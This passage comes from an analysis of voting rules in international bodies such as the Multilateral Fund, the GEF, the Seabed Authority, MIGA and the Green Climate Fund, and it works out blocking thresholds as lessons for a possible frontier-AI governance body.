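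The reasons for the final wording can only be inferred. The industrialised countries badly wanted China and India to join, and the change was part of a package that also included the Fund. After the parties adopted the amendment, India's representative said that the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns. She and her Chinese counterpart said they would recommend the amendment to their governments. Her remark covered the whole amendment, so it doesn't show how much the voting clause mattered compared with the money.

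The consumption test would also have worked less well as countries phased out CFCs. Industrialised countries were due to stop using CFCs by 2000, while developing countries covered by Article 5 could delay their own cuts by ten years, so the developing countries' share of the remaining consumption would have risen towards 100 percent. If the test referred to current consumption, as its wording seems to allow, the developing countries would have gained a veto as the industrialised countries lost theirs. A rule that weighted votes by compute could have the same problem if some states cut their compute under the agreement and others did not.

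Developing countries could bargain for an equal say largely because they could undermine the Montreal Protocol by staying out. Most non-holders of frontier AI lack that leverage because they could not build a rival system. They may have to accept less than developing countries got under the Protocol, unless the holders need their help, for example to stop developers from moving abroad to avoid the rules.

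### Fourteen members and ten votes

The Fund's Executive Committee has seven members from each group. Each group chooses its own members, and the annual Meeting of the Parties endorses the choice. The chair alternates every year between the groups, and the vice-chair comes from the other group. According to UNEP's *Annex V*, the Committee plans the Fund's budget, sets the criteria for projects and decides whether to approve those with agreed incremental costs above $500,000. It also reviews disagreements over smaller requests.

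Rule 17 in UNEP's *Annex VI* tells the Committee to decide by consensus whenever possible. If that fails, a decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a majority of those voting in each group. When all 14 vote, two-thirds is 9.33, so a proposal needs ten votes, and a majority of seven is four. The closest cases are:

| Article 5 members in favour | Other members in favour | Total | Result |
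|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 10 | Fails, without a majority of the other members |
| 6 | 4 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | Passes |
| 5 | 4 | 9 | Fails, one vote short of two-thirds |

The same results hold with the groups reversed. Four members of one group can block a proposal because only three votes in favour remain in that group. Any five members can also block a proposal because only nine votes remain in total. Four opponents split between the two groups cannot block it. For example, if two members of each group vote against a proposal, it passes with five votes from each group.

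The requirement for separate majorities adds little protection here. It rules out only 70 of the 1,471 combinations of members that have at least ten votes, all with seven members of one group and three of the other. Most of the protection comes from the equal number of seats together with the two-thirds threshold. Each group has at most seven votes, so it needs at least three from the other group to reach ten, and the requirement for separate majorities raises that to four.

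Members who abstain do not count as voting, so abstaining is much weaker than voting against, unlike under the IMF's special majorities. Suppose all seven Article 5 members and three of the others support a project. It fails if the remaining four vote against it, but if they abstain it passes by ten votes to none, with the support of all three members of their group who voted.

UNEP's *Executive Committee*, an online description of the body, says the rule ensures that neither donors nor recipients dominate the Fund. That is a fair description of the voting, but a failed vote affects the two sides differently. If four contributors block a project, the money stays in the Fund and the recipient goes without. Four recipients can block a new condition on funding, which leaves the old criteria in place. Recipients can therefore protect terms they already have more easily than they can get new money.

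Poor countries (the Article 5 parties) have some leverage outside the Committee if rich countries withhold money. Under the London Amendment, an Article 5 party can notify the secretariat that it cannot meet its obligations because it has not received enough money or technology. The parties then cannot start non-compliance proceedings against it until their next Meeting has considered the matter. The Meeting decides by the same rule it uses for the Fund, which is consensus if possible and otherwise a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of each group.

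### Equal votes for unequal payers

Each Committee member has one vote, regardless of how much its country pays into the Fund or how much of the chemicals it produces. UNEP's *Decision XXXVII/19* lists the 2026 members from Article 5 parties as Brazil, Cameroon, Cuba, India, Kuwait, Lesotho and Mexico, and the others as Australia, Austria, Belgium, France, Japan, Kazakhstan and the United States. Kazakhstan's vote therefore counts as much as that of the United States. Together, the United States, Japan and France could block a project only with the support of at least one other member of their group or two Article 5 members.

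The contributors share the cost according to the United Nations scale of assessments, which depends mainly on national income. Tolba had recommended basing contributions on countries' 1986 CFC consumption, which would have charged them according to the damage they did. Under either method, some contributors pay far more than others but have the same vote.

Large contributors can still influence the Fund. Each can direct up to 20 percent of its contribution to eligible projects in countries it selects, though the Committee checks every year that this spending meets the parties' criteria. They also seem to get seats more often. The United States and Japan were on the first Committee, in 1990, and again on those of 2025 and 2026. No rule reserves seats for them, but their group chooses its own members and has good reason to keep its main contributors involved. Large producers among the Article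 5 parties have no guaranteed seat either. China was a member in 2025 but is not in 2026.

A rule with two groups protects only the interests on which those groups differ. When the parties set up the Committee, the representative of Trinidad and Tobago asked that small islands and low-lying countries be explicitly represented in future decision-making bodies. The rule did not treat these countries as a separate group, so the other Article 5 members could outvote them within their own group. The interests of non-holders of frontier AI would also differ, for example between countries with large data centres and countries with almost no compute.

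### The same rule in the full Meeting

The rule works differently in the full Meeting of the Parties because the two groups are very unequal in size. The Protocol has 198 parties, of which about 148 are Article 5 parties. The other 50 include the European Union, which can vote only in place of its 27 member states, so a full vote would have about 148 votes from Article 5 parties and 49 from the others. An adjustment would need 132 of the 197 votes, including at least 75 from Article 5 parties and 25 from the others.

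Any 66 parties could block a decision. Parties outside Article 5 could do so with only 25 votes, about 13 percent of the total, while Article 5 parties acting alone would need 66.

The required majority of Article 5 parties no longer makes any difference when everyone votes. Even if all 49 others support a proposal, it needs 83 Article 5 votes to reach 132, which is more than half of that group. The required majority of the other group matters a great deal, because without it 132 developing countries could impose faster cuts on every industrialised country without any of their votes. In 1990 the clause helped both groups, and it made blocking especially easy for the developing countries, then a minority. As more of them joined, it came to protect only the industrialised countries.

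The change also allowed the European Union's 27 members to block any adjustment by voting together, because they have more than half of the 49 votes outside Article 5. The United States has one vote and would need 24 allies in the same group to do the same. On the 2025 Committee, EU members held four of the seven seats outside Article 5 (Belgium, Italy, Lithuania and Sweden), enough to block there too. Frontier AI has far fewer than 49 holders, so requiring a separate majority of holders could give two or three governments a veto.

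It is unclear whether the parties have ever held a formal vote under these clauses. In London they adopted the adjustments, the amendment and the terms of the Fund by consensus. UNEP's *Report of the Executive Director* confirms that the 1987 procedure still governed the adjustments, so the largest consumers still had their special position when they agreed to give it up.

Some governments accepted a slower phase-out than they wanted. Thirteen of them, including Canada, West Germany and Australia, declared that they would stop using CFCs by 1997, three years before the agreed date. The European Commission endorsed the declaration and said it had accepted the slower schedule only reluctantly. Even with all the Community's members, this group had about 21 of the 53 votes, too few to pass a faster phase-out. It could have blocked the London schedule, but that would have left the weaker 1987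 controls in force.

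## A majority of countries and a majority of contributions: the Global Environment Facility

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in poorer countries, mostly through grants. Like the founders of the Multilateral Fund, its founders needed to stop donors and recipients from overruling each other, but they chose a different rule. In a formal vote, a proposal needs support from 60 percent of the GEF's participating countries, and the countries in favor must have given 60 percent of total contributions. The GEF's founding document, the Instrument, calls this a double weighted majority.

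### Out of the World Bank

The GEF began as a French proposal in 1989. Two years later the World Bank, the United Nations Development Programme and UNEP set it up as a pilot with about $1 billion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025). The Bank administered the pilot, and each country's voting power depended on its share of the Bank's capital. This gave donors the kind of control that China and the Group of 77 had resisted for the ozone fund a year earlier.

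Developing countries called for more democratic decision-making. In April 1992 the participants agreed to change the GEF's structure, and the new UN treaties on climate change and biodiversity called for the same, according to the GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). The treaties probably strengthened the developing countries' position. Donors wanted the GEF to handle the money promised in the treaties, but developing countries would be most of the parties and could have held out for a separate fund, as they had under the Montreal Protocol. Under the Instrument, the GEF still serves both treaties only "on an interim basis".

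Representatives of 73 states accepted the Instrument in Geneva in March 1994, and it took effect that July. The GEF became a separate institution, although the World Bank still houses it and holds its money as trustee.

The voting rule applies only to the GEF's Council, which meets twice a year and approves policies and spending. The Assembly, in which all participating countries meet every four years, can amend the Instrument only by consensus, and the three founding agencies must then adopt the change under their own procedures. A majority therefore cannot vote to remove either half of the rule. Even so, the changes that the Assembly approved in 2002, 2006 and 2010 took effect within about eight to thirteen months, while the IMF's last quota reform took five years.

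### How the Council counts votes

The Council has 32 members: 16 from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Each member represents a constituency of one or more countries. In a formal vote, a member casts the votes of all the countries it represents and may split them, under paragraph 26 of the Instrument (paragraph 25 before a recent renumbering).

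In 2025, for example, one member represented Australia, New Zealand and South Korea. If South Korea had disagreed with the other two, the member could have cast two countries' votes for a proposal and one against, with each country's contributions counting toward the side it chose. An IMF director would have had to cast all the group's votes the same way. A group's number of Council seats therefore affects who can speak and bargain, but not the result of a vote if every member follows its countries' wishes.

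The Instrument allows members to split their votes but does not require it. A member could therefore cast every vote in its constituency the same way, even if some of the countries disagreed. If the 18 constituencies of recipient countries contained about 150 countries, nine members with average-sized constituencies could cast the votes of about 75 countries.

The countries in each constituency choose their Council member by agreement, and if they cannot agree, the current member stays in office. Under the GEF's rules of procedure (GEF, 2024), the principles for Council decisions also apply to this choice unless the constituency decides otherwise. A constituency's one large donor could therefore block a candidate. It is unclear how the contributions count would apply in a constituency whose countries have given nothing.

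### Seventy-five countries or a few donors

The GEF has 186 participating countries. A proposal needs 60 percent of them, or 112, in favour, so 75 can block it. The World Bank's *GEF Trust Fund Financial Report* (2025) gives 182 participants, which would lower the figures to 110 and 73.

According to the same report, governments had pledged the equivalent of about $24.9 billion by the end of September 2025 and had yet to pay about $1.2 billion of it. The Instrument bases voting power on "actual cumulative contributions", which suggests that unpaid pledges do not count, leaving about $23.7 billion. This total is approximate because it depends on exchange rates, and it omits some financing from the pilot phase that also earns votes.

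| | Count of countries | Count of contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 186 | About $23.7 billion |
| Needed to pass | 112 | About $14.2 billion |
| Needed to block | 75 | More than about $9.5 billion |

Three donors could block a proposal if they had given an average of about $3.2 billion each, and four could if they had averaged about $2.4 billion. The United States, Japan and Germany, the largest contributors over the GEF's history, have probably given slightly more than 40 percent of all contributions between them. If they fall short, adding the United Kingdom or France would almost certainly be enough. Recipients would have to organise 75 countries to block the same proposal.

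No single donor seems to have given anywhere near 40 percent of the money, so none has a veto like the one the United States has at the IMF. But this depends on how evenly contributions are spread among donors. If a frontier AI body counted contributions of compute this way, a single holder could easily exceed 40 percent and block every proposal.

Both thresholds are shares of the total, so abstaining or being absent has the same effect as voting against, as under the IMF's special majorities. This makes blocking on the count of countries a little easier than it sounds, because the 75 countries needed can include governments that never sent their member any instructions.

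Under the Montreal Protocol, it takes 25 industrialised countries to block a proposal in a full Meeting, whatever each one pays. In the GEF, by contrast, the large donors can block a proposal without the small ones, which have little chance of blocking one without the large donors' support. A country that has given 0.5 percent of the money has one vote out of 186 when countries are counted and almost no weight when contributions are counted, much like a recipient.

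The rule also does not assign donors and recipients to separate groups. India and South Africa, both developing countries, paid instalments to the fund in late 2025. Their votes therefore count toward both the majority of countries and the majority of contributions, and they can side with either donors or recipients.

Neither donors nor recipients can pass a proposal without support from the other group. If 40 countries had given all the money and agreed on a proposal, they would still need 72 others. The remaining countries, even if they all agreed, would need the support of donors who had given 60 percent of the money. A coalition that divides both groups could also pass a proposal, such as most of the donors with about half of the recipients.

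### Old contributions keep their weight

Votes depend on everything a country has given since the pilot, so they change slowly. Donors add to the fund about every four years. In the ninth round, which ended in 2026, they made initial pledges of $3.9 billion, according to IISD's *GEF-9 Replenishment Represents Renewed Confidence in Multilateralism*. If one new donor had paid that whole amount, it would have had less than 14 percent of all contributions, too little to block a proposal without help from older donors.

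A donor that stops paying loses its weight just as slowly. If it has 15 percent of contributions today, it would still have about 13 percent after the ninth round and about 10 percent after two more rounds of the same size. The rule permanently rewards donors for past contributions instead of giving them a vote on future ones. The Instrument does not mention inflation, so a dollar from 1994 seems to count as much as one from 2026, although it bought more.

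This protects governments that paid early against newcomers, but it does less to encourage those early donors to keep paying. A large donor's main leverage over the next funding round may be that it can give less, whatever its share of the votes.

### What it takes to force a vote

The Council must first try to decide by consensus. If its members have made all practicable efforts on a matter of substance and consensus still seems impossible to reach, any member, even one that represents a single country, may alone demand a formal vote.

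However, the Council rarely votes at once. Someone must first give every member the motion in writing, and the Council normally votes only at its next meeting. Regular meetings are usually in June and December, so the wait is about six months. For an urgent decision, the chief executive and the elected co-chair can shorten the wait by calling a special meeting with four weeks' notice. A lone opponent can therefore withhold consensus to delay a proposal that most members support, but it cannot stop one that would win 60 percent on both counts. A delay of several months might matter much more for a decision about a new AI system than for a forestry project.

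The procedure makes an exception for proposals already sent to members between meetings. If a decision cannot wait but does not justify a special meeting, the chief executive may send it to members and give them at least two weeks to object. If anyone objects, it goes on the agenda of the next meeting, where the Council can vote on it without another wait. If nobody objects, the decision passes, although a decision with financial implications also needs replies from at least two-thirds of members, or 22 of the 32. Members who do not reply therefore usually help the proposal pass, though their silence would count against it in a formal vote.

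Members can also block decisions without voting. The Council needs 22 members for a quorum, so any 11 could stop it from deciding anything if they and their alternates stayed away. Either the 14 members from developed countries or the 18 from recipient constituencies could do this as a group.

At least four members can also ask the Council to review an individual project at its next meeting if they think it breaks the Instrument or the GEF's policies, according to the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). The Council approves projects in batches, called work programmes, and the chief executive later endorses each project so that the agency running it can give final approval. If members have asked for a review, the chief executive may endorse the project only if the Council finds that it complies.

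The request reverses the default outcome. A project that would have gone ahead unless somebody acted now stops unless the Council finds in its favour, either by consensus or by a vote with 60 percent of countries and 60 percent of contributions behind it. Objectors backed by donors with more than 40 percent of contributions can therefore stop the project, even though they could not have won a vote against it.

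### Consensus over objections

The Council appears never to have held a formal vote. Such a vote would leave a clear record, because the rules provide for a roll call and require the meeting's public summary to list the votes cast on behalf of each country.

Members usually find a way to proceed without a vote. In June 2025, for example, one member expressed concern about projects in a country that was not eligible for development aid, and many thought that too few agencies were getting most of the money. The Council still approved the whole $190.9 million work programme, subject to comments members had made or would submit in writing over the next month, the Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported.

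In June 2026 the Council was divided over a draft agreement with a new treaty on the high seas. Many members wanted to approve the text unchanged, because negotiators had struggled to reach a compromise. Others wanted to collect comments and submit a revised version to the treaty's first conference. *71st GEF Council Highlights* (Tsioumanis, Muzurakis and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Council suspended the item for informal negotiations, and mentions no demand for a vote.

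A dispute over Bhutan in 2020 seems to have tested the limits of consensus in the Council. Indian newspapers reported that China objected to a project at the Sakteng Wildlife Sanctuary, in eastern Bhutan, claiming that the site was in disputed territory. According to these reports, the Council recorded the objection but still adopted the work programme in June.

If so, consensus at the GEF does not give every member a veto. The rules do not define consensus and leave the chair to determine whether it exists. China could still have demanded a formal vote, but winning would have required the support of either 74 other countries or the largest donors. It had little prospect of either, and a vote would probably have delayed the programme until December without changing the result. The voting rule may therefore have affected the decision even though nobody used it, because everyone could work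 out that China would lose.

A large donor in the same position would have been harder to ignore. If the United States had objected with the support of Japan and Germany, a formal vote would probably have defeated the programme, so the chair would have had good reason to keep looking for agreement.

### Voting by count and account

The GEF's rule is a version of voting by count and account, a method O'Neill and Peleg recommend for international organisations in general. Each member votes once, and the organisation counts the supporters and adds up their weights. The weights can be contributions or another measure agreed in advance, such as population. A proposal passes if its supporters make up more than half of the members and hold more than half of the total weight. Rabbi Krochmal, whose ruling in the dispute over the shamash gave O'Neill and Peleg the idea, called these a majority of numbers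 and a majority of structure.

A two-chamber parliament also requires two majorities, but its chambers have different members, who can disagree. O'Neill and Peleg think a second chamber would make no sense in an organisation of governments, since each government would send the same instructions to both.

They argue that counting countries and contributions separately avoids the arbitrary choice that comes with basic votes. A body with basic votes has to decide what share of the votes countries get simply for being members and what share they get for their money. Large members want the membership share to be low, small members want it to be high, and no figure stands out as fair. The African Development Bank had set it at 45 percent, while at the Inter-American Development Bank it had fallen from 3 percent to 0.07 percent by the time they wrote.

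O'Neill and Peleg's five-member example (12, 16, 16, 16 and 40 votes), in which basic votes take away the smallest member's power, also shows the effect of counting both members and votes. The rules in the last two rows of the table require the support of three of the five members, and the rule in the last row also requires 51 of the original votes. The figures in the table are Banzhaf indices.

| Rule | Smallest member | Each middle member | Largest member | Combinations that pass, out of 32 |
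|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes by size | 9% | 9% | 64% | 16 |
| A quarter of votes shared equally | 0% | 17% | 50% | 16 |
| One vote each | 20% | 20% | 20% | 16 |
| Count and account | 15% | 15% | 38% | 12 |

Count and account gives the smallest member more power than it had at the start. The largest member has less power than under votes by size, but much more than under one vote each. Peleg proved in 1991 that this holds generally. By a related measure, the Shapley-Shubik index, count and account always distributes power at least as equally as votes by size alone and is at least as favourable to large members as one vote each. O'Neill and Peleg note that the result extends to thresholds other than half, so it also covers the GEF's 60 percent.

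O'Neill and Peleg find a similar problem with voting floors, which guarantee each member a minimum number of votes. A floor meant to help the smallest member can also help the largest, at the expense of those in between. Suppose four members have 1, 2, 2 and 6 votes, and a proposal needs two-thirds of the total, or 8. The largest member needs one of the two middle members, and the smallest has no power. If a floor raises the smallest member to 2 votes, the threshold is still 8, but the largest member can now win with any one of the other three. Its Banzhaf index rises from 60 to 70 percent, and the smallest member's rises from zero to 10 percent. Each middle member's index falls from 20 to 10 percent, even though it has as many votes as before.

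Adding a second majority can only make it harder to pass a proposal. The last column of the five-member table shows that count and account rules out a quarter of the combinations that would have won under any of the other rules. O'Neill and Peleg say that in their calculations, some of which use United Nations voting records, it is only slightly more conservative than a simple majority of countries. That may be right for governments that tend to vote together, but the claim is about two 50 percent thresholds. At the GEF's 60 percent, the count of countries alone would defeat all but about 3 proposals in 1,000 if each of the 186 participants voted by coin toss.

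Their claim that the rule is easy to negotiate is less convincing. They think members would settle on 50 percent with little haggling because it is the obvious number. But by their own account, none of the bodies they found with a similar rule seems to have used 50 percent for both counts. The GEF's founders chose 60 percent. Members also have to agree on the second measure, and a country with a large population would prefer a different one from a country with a large economy.

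They also warn against setting both thresholds below half, because two opposing groups could then each claim to have won. If both thresholds were 45 percent, for example, one group could pass a proposal and the rest could pass its opposite.

### A double majority for the IMF

The GEF's founders replaced the World Bank's voting rule for one programme, and reformers have since asked whether the Bank and the IMF should change their own voting rules. In *Enhancing the Voice of Developing Countries in the World Bank*, Jakobeit asks whether the GEF is an exception or a model. Ngaire Woods, a political economist at Oxford, has proposed a double majority for the IMF, and the political scientists Jonathan Strand and David Rapkin have modelled how it would redistribute power there.

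O'Neill and Peleg's version of the rule makes it possible to estimate the size of the change. Suppose an ordinary IMF decision, such as a loan, needed more than half of the weighted votes and the support of at least 96 of the 191 members, with each country voting separately. If every country decided its vote by tossing a coin, the results would be roughly as follows.

| | Weighted votes only | Weighted votes and a majority of members |
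|---|---|---|
| How often the United States decides the result | 76 times in 100 | 41 times in 100 |
| How often Ethiopia decides the result | 1 time in 400 | 1 time in 33 |
| How often a proposal passes | 50 times in 100 | 30 times in 100 |

The United States loses influence because its 16.49 percent of the votes cannot pass a proposal that too few countries support. Ethiopia gains influence because its vote, however small its quota, would decide the count of members whenever the other 190 split evenly. The ratio of their influence falls from about 300 to 1 to about 14 to 1, a far greater change than basic votes have produced.

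The main effect would probably be on which coalitions could form. To approve a loan, the G7 countries would need the support of 89 more countries as well as the extra votes they need now, so they would have to offer something to governments they can now ignore. And 96 members with as few votes as Ethiopia, together holding less than 9 percent of the total, could block a loan or the conditions attached to it.

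Borrowers could not approve a loan on easier terms, because members with half of the votes could still refuse. They would gain much more power to stop decisions than to make them. This power has a drawback for countries that need money quickly, because a blocked loan leaves them without funds. Creditors who disliked a programme could also stop it by persuading enough small countries to oppose it.

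O'Neill and Peleg think such a rule is easier to adopt when an organisation begins than later. They cite a 1994 document in which Germany's governing party suggested counting both countries and population in the European Union's Council. France opposed the idea at a conference in 1997 because it had as many votes as Germany and would have lost that equality. The IMF's members would face a similar obstacle. Adopting a double majority for ordinary decisions would require amending the Articles, which needs the consent of the United States, and the change would cut US influence over those decisions by nearly half.

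## Chambers, equalised votes and blocking counts in other bodies

A voting rule can protect a group of states without requiring its approval. In the International Seabed Authority, several groups can block a decision but don't have to approve it. The Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency (MIGA) gives developed members as a group the same total number of votes as developing members, and the Green Climate Fund lets any four members of the same group defeat a proposal.

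### The Seabed Authority's chambers

The International Seabed Authority controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. Few states have the money and technology to mine there, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals as the common heritage of mankind. A 1994 agreement rewrote the 1982 Convention's rules on mining before the Convention took effect.

Most decisions on mining start in a Council of 36 members, which the full Assembly elects in groups. The groups form four chambers, according to the Centre for International Law's *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994).

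| Chamber | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2 percent of world consumption or imports of the minerals |
| Investors | 4 | Four of the eight states that have invested most in seabed mining |
| Exporters | 4 | Major exporters of the same minerals from mines on land, including at least two developing states that depend on them |
| Developing states | Varies | Six states with special interests, such as islands and landlocked countries, plus the developing states among 18 members elected by region |

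Developed states with regional seats belong to no chamber, so their votes count only toward the total. A state that qualifies for more than one group can represent only one, so a large importer that also invests in mining has to choose between them. In the GEF, by contrast, India's vote counts toward both majorities.

The Council votes on a matter of substance only after efforts at consensus have failed. A proposal then needs the votes of two-thirds of the members present and voting, and it fails if a majority in any chamber opposes it. If all 36 vote, it needs 24 votes, so any 13 members can block it. Three of the four investors can also block it with only a twelfth of the votes, as can three consumers or three exporters.

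The Assembly, in which every member has a vote, cannot easily bypass the chambers, because on any matter the Council also handles, it must either act on the Council's recommendation or send it back. Wolfrum (1995) notes that many questions need the consent of two of the Authority's organs, and that the 1994 agreement greatly strengthened this approach.

Miners have even stronger protection when they apply for a permit. If the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission recommends a mining plan, the Council can reject it only by two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of those voting in each chamber. Any two of the four investors can therefore prevent rejection by voting against it. If the Council does not act, normally within 60 days, the plan counts as approved.

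If the Commission recommends against a plan or makes no recommendation, the default is rejection. The plan then needs two-thirds of the Council, and three exporters who fear competition from the seabed can block it. The Commission itself decides by a simple majority, so one vote on a technical committee can determine which side needs a large coalition. If a frontier AI body copied this clause, a training run that its experts recommended would go ahead unless a majority of the holders also wanted to stop it.

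The agreement also protected investors through its rule for entry into force, which required the consent of 40 states. Seven of these had to come from a list of states with early interests in seabed mining, and five of those seven had to be developed countries.

### Why the United States stayed outside

The United States has never joined the Authority. Forethought suggests it stayed out because the other members would not accept weighted voting, but this explains little of what happened after 1994.

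When the US government refused to sign the Convention in 1982, it objected to how the Council would make decisions. The Convention then required two-thirds or three-quarters of the Council's votes, depending on the subject, and did not divide the Council into chambers. The government also objected to limits on seabed production and to rules that would have made companies share their mining technology.

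The 1994 agreement added the chambers, removed the production limits, and left developing countries to seek technology on commercial terms. It also ended members' obligation to finance a mine for the Enterprise, the Authority's own mining company. According to a passage on UNCLOS Debate, a website that collects arguments about the Convention, the United States and other developed countries had lobbied for these concessions.

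The agreement also offers a seat among the consumers to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention took effect, which was the United States. A state in that seat would need two allies in the chamber to block an ordinary decision. It could block some of the most sensitive decisions alone, because the Council can make them only by consensus. Forethought lists the distribution of mining benefits as one of these. The United States would have had as complete a veto over that decision as it has over IMF quotas.

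The US government signed the agreement in 1994, so the lack of weighted votes did not stop it from trying to join. The obstacle since then has been the Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes. In 2012, 34 of the 100 senators said they would oppose the Convention, just enough to defeat it, and the Senate has never voted on it. Opponents have objected to a loss of sovereignty and payments to an international body, among other things. Weighted votes might have won over a few of them, but would not have resolved either objection.

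A holder's government might similarly negotiate a voting rule for frontier AI that it liked and still fail to get it ratified at home.

### Equal totals in the Guarantee Agency

MIGA, part of the World Bank Group, insures foreign investors against political risks such as expropriation and war. Its founders wanted developed and developing members to have an equal say while giving larger shareholders more votes. The *Convention Establishing the Multilateral Investment Guarantee Agency* (1985) gives each member 177 membership votes plus one vote per share.

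Membership votes work like the IMF's basic votes, but they have a different purpose. They can equalise the two sides because developed countries hold more shares and developing countries have more members. If *n*₁ developed members hold *S*₁ shares and *n*₂ developing members hold *S*₂, the number of membership votes *m* that gives both sides the same total is

*m* = (*S*₁ − *S*₂) / (*n*₂ − *n*₁)

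Suppose 25 developed members hold 60,000 shares and 125 developing members hold 40,000. The formula gives each member 20,000 / 100, or 200, membership votes. The developed members then have 5,000 membership votes and 60,000 share votes, while the developing members have 25,000 and 40,000, so each side has 65,000. Membership votes make up 23 percent of the total, about four times the proportion that basic votes make up at the IMF.

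This avoids one of the arguments that O'Neill and Peleg describe, over how many votes countries should get simply for being members. Once the two sides agree to have equal total votes, the formula determines this number. But they still have to agree on which countries belong to each side. In this example, if a developing member with 5,000 shares moved to the developed group, every country would need about 306 membership votes to restore equality.

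A fixed number such as 177 produces equal totals only if the expected countries join and buy the expected shares. The founders therefore guaranteed each side at least 40 percent of the votes for the first three years. If only 75 developing countries had joined in the example, with 24,000 shares, they would have had 39,000 of 104,000 votes, or 37.5 percent. To bring them to 40 percent, they would have received about 4,330 supplementary votes, divided in proportion to their shares.

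During those three years, every decision also needed at least two-thirds of all votes, from members holding at least 55 percent of the shares. If the two sides had equal vote totals, each would have needed about a third of the other's votes to pass a decision. The Convention keeps this special majority for some decisions, including capital increases. Since the three years ended in 1991, most decisions have needed only a majority of the votes cast.

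Equal totals protect a group much less under a simple majority. If all 125 developing members in the example agree, they need just one developed member, however small, to outvote the other 24. The developed members, if they all agree, likewise need just one developing member. Each side can therefore prevent the other from winning only if it stays completely united. If both sides did so on MIGA's Board, the vote would be tied, and the World Bank's president, who has always been an American, would cast the deciding vote.

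The two categories of members still have equal vote totals, although the supplementary votes have expired. The World Bank's data catalogue, updated in August 2026, says each member has its share votes plus "parity votes", calculated so that the two categories have the same total. This suggests that the number of parity votes per member now adjusts as members join or buy shares, although the Convention, last amended in 2010, still gives it as 177. It is unclear when or how the practice changed. The catalogue also says that members choose their category when they join, and that the categories were "originally" developed and developing countries.

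If non-holders of frontier AI had half of all votes under such a rule, they would still be vulnerable, because a holder could offer one of them chips or model access in return for its vote.

### The Green Climate Fund's blocking count

The Green Climate Fund pays for climate projects in developing countries. Its Board has 12 members from developed countries and 12 from developing ones, and its charter calls for decisions by consensus. The charter also required the Board to agree on a procedure for when consensus failed. The Board took years to do so, and until then a single member could block a project. Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects* reports that the United States had recently intervened against a Chinese project.

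In 2014, developed countries on the Green Climate Fund (GCF) Board proposed linking votes to contributions. Developing countries refused because they regarded the Board as a body of equals. By 2019, developed countries were making new contributions conditional on a voting rule, according to *Intense discussions at GCF Board prior to adoption of decision on voting* (Bose, 2019), written for Third World Network, an advocacy organisation that often supports developing countries' positions.

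The Board's two co-chairs, from Sudan and the United Kingdom, suggested requiring two-thirds of the Board and two-thirds of each group. The US member wanted to require at least 75 percent of the Board, and the Egyptian member wanted any three members of one group to be able to block a policy decision. Eight members negotiated until about 3 a.m. on 9 July, when they agreed on a compromise.

Under the final rule, a proposal needs the support of at least four-fifths of the members present and voting, and it fails if four or more members from either group vote against it. The full terms are in an annex to the Green Climate Fund's *Report of the twenty-third meeting of the Board* (2019). If all 24 members vote, the two versions compare as follows.

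| | Co-chairs' proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed in favour | 16, with 8 from each group | 20 |
| Smallest group of opponents that can block | 5 from the same group | 4 from the same group |
| Largest number of opponents that can lose | 8, with 4 from each group | 4, from both groups |

The compromise made proposals much harder to pass, mainly because of the four-fifths threshold. Any five opponents can defeat a proposal, whichever group they come from, so the special count matters only when exactly four members oppose it and all four belong to the same group.

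Liberia's member objected on behalf of the least developed countries, which have one seat. He argued that blocking a proposal would be harder for them than for other groups because they would need the votes of three other developing-country members. The rule treats developing countries as one group, although the poorest may not want the same things as China or Saudi Arabia.

The Board still needs consensus to exclude particular developing countries from a type of finance, to let donors restrict their contributions to particular regions or sectors, to move the headquarters, or to change the voting rule. A single member can still veto these decisions, so Climate Home News' headline is right about projects but too broad for the Fund as a whole.

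For appointments, members of the Green Climate Fund's Board instead vote by secret ballot, in rounds, until one candidate has two-thirds of the votes. The Board then confirms the result by consensus. Since 2022, if a member still refuses to accept the result, the Board can use the four-fifths rule, according to the Fund's *Next steps in the event that a Board member is unable to* (2022).

### A vote about whether to vote

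The Green Climate Fund's *Report on the activities of the Co-Chairs* (2019) records a decision in which the Board confirmed that it would vote only "as a last resort". The co-chairs must first determine that all efforts at consensus have failed. If a member objects, the determination needs the support of four-fifths of the members voting.

The Board used this procedure in mid-2021, during a dispute over how to measure the Fund's results. Bose (2021) reports in *Green Fund Board wrangles over decision-making procedures* that the US member asked the co-chairs to declare that consensus had failed. The co-chairs decided that there was still room for discussion, and developed countries objected. The co-chairs then put their decision to a vote, with 12 in favour, 8 against and 4 abstentions.

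This was 60 percent of those who voted for or against, well short of four-fifths, so the Board did not confirm that talks should continue. But it had not decided that they had failed either. A small group resumed negotiating, and the Board adopted the policy on the last day of the meeting.

Egypt's member argued that the procedure should not have applied, because it was meant for challenges to a finding that consensus had failed. His reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, but the Fund's lawyers relied on its wording, which allows an objection to the co-chairs' determination and doesn't specify what that determination must be. The vote did not test the four-member block on an actual proposal.

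### In favour, or merely not against

A Seabed Authority decision requires that none of the four chambers oppose it by a majority, not that all four vote in favour, as Forethought says. In a chamber of four, a tie is therefore enough. If each member voted by tossing a coin, such a chamber would meet the actual test 11 times in 16, but would have the three votes in favour needed for Forethought's test only 5 times in 16. The two tests give the same result in a group with an odd number of members, such as the seven on each side of the Multilateral Fund's Executive Committee, if everyone votes.

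Abstentions create further differences. The table shows whether a proposal with enough votes in the whole body would also pass the test within a chamber of four.

| Votes in the chamber | Majority of all members in favour | Majority of those voting in favour | No majority of all members against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 for, 1 against | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| 2 for, 2 against | Fails | Fails | Passes |
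| 1 for, 3 abstain | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| 1 for, 2 against, 1 abstains | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| 4 abstain | Fails | Fails | Passes |

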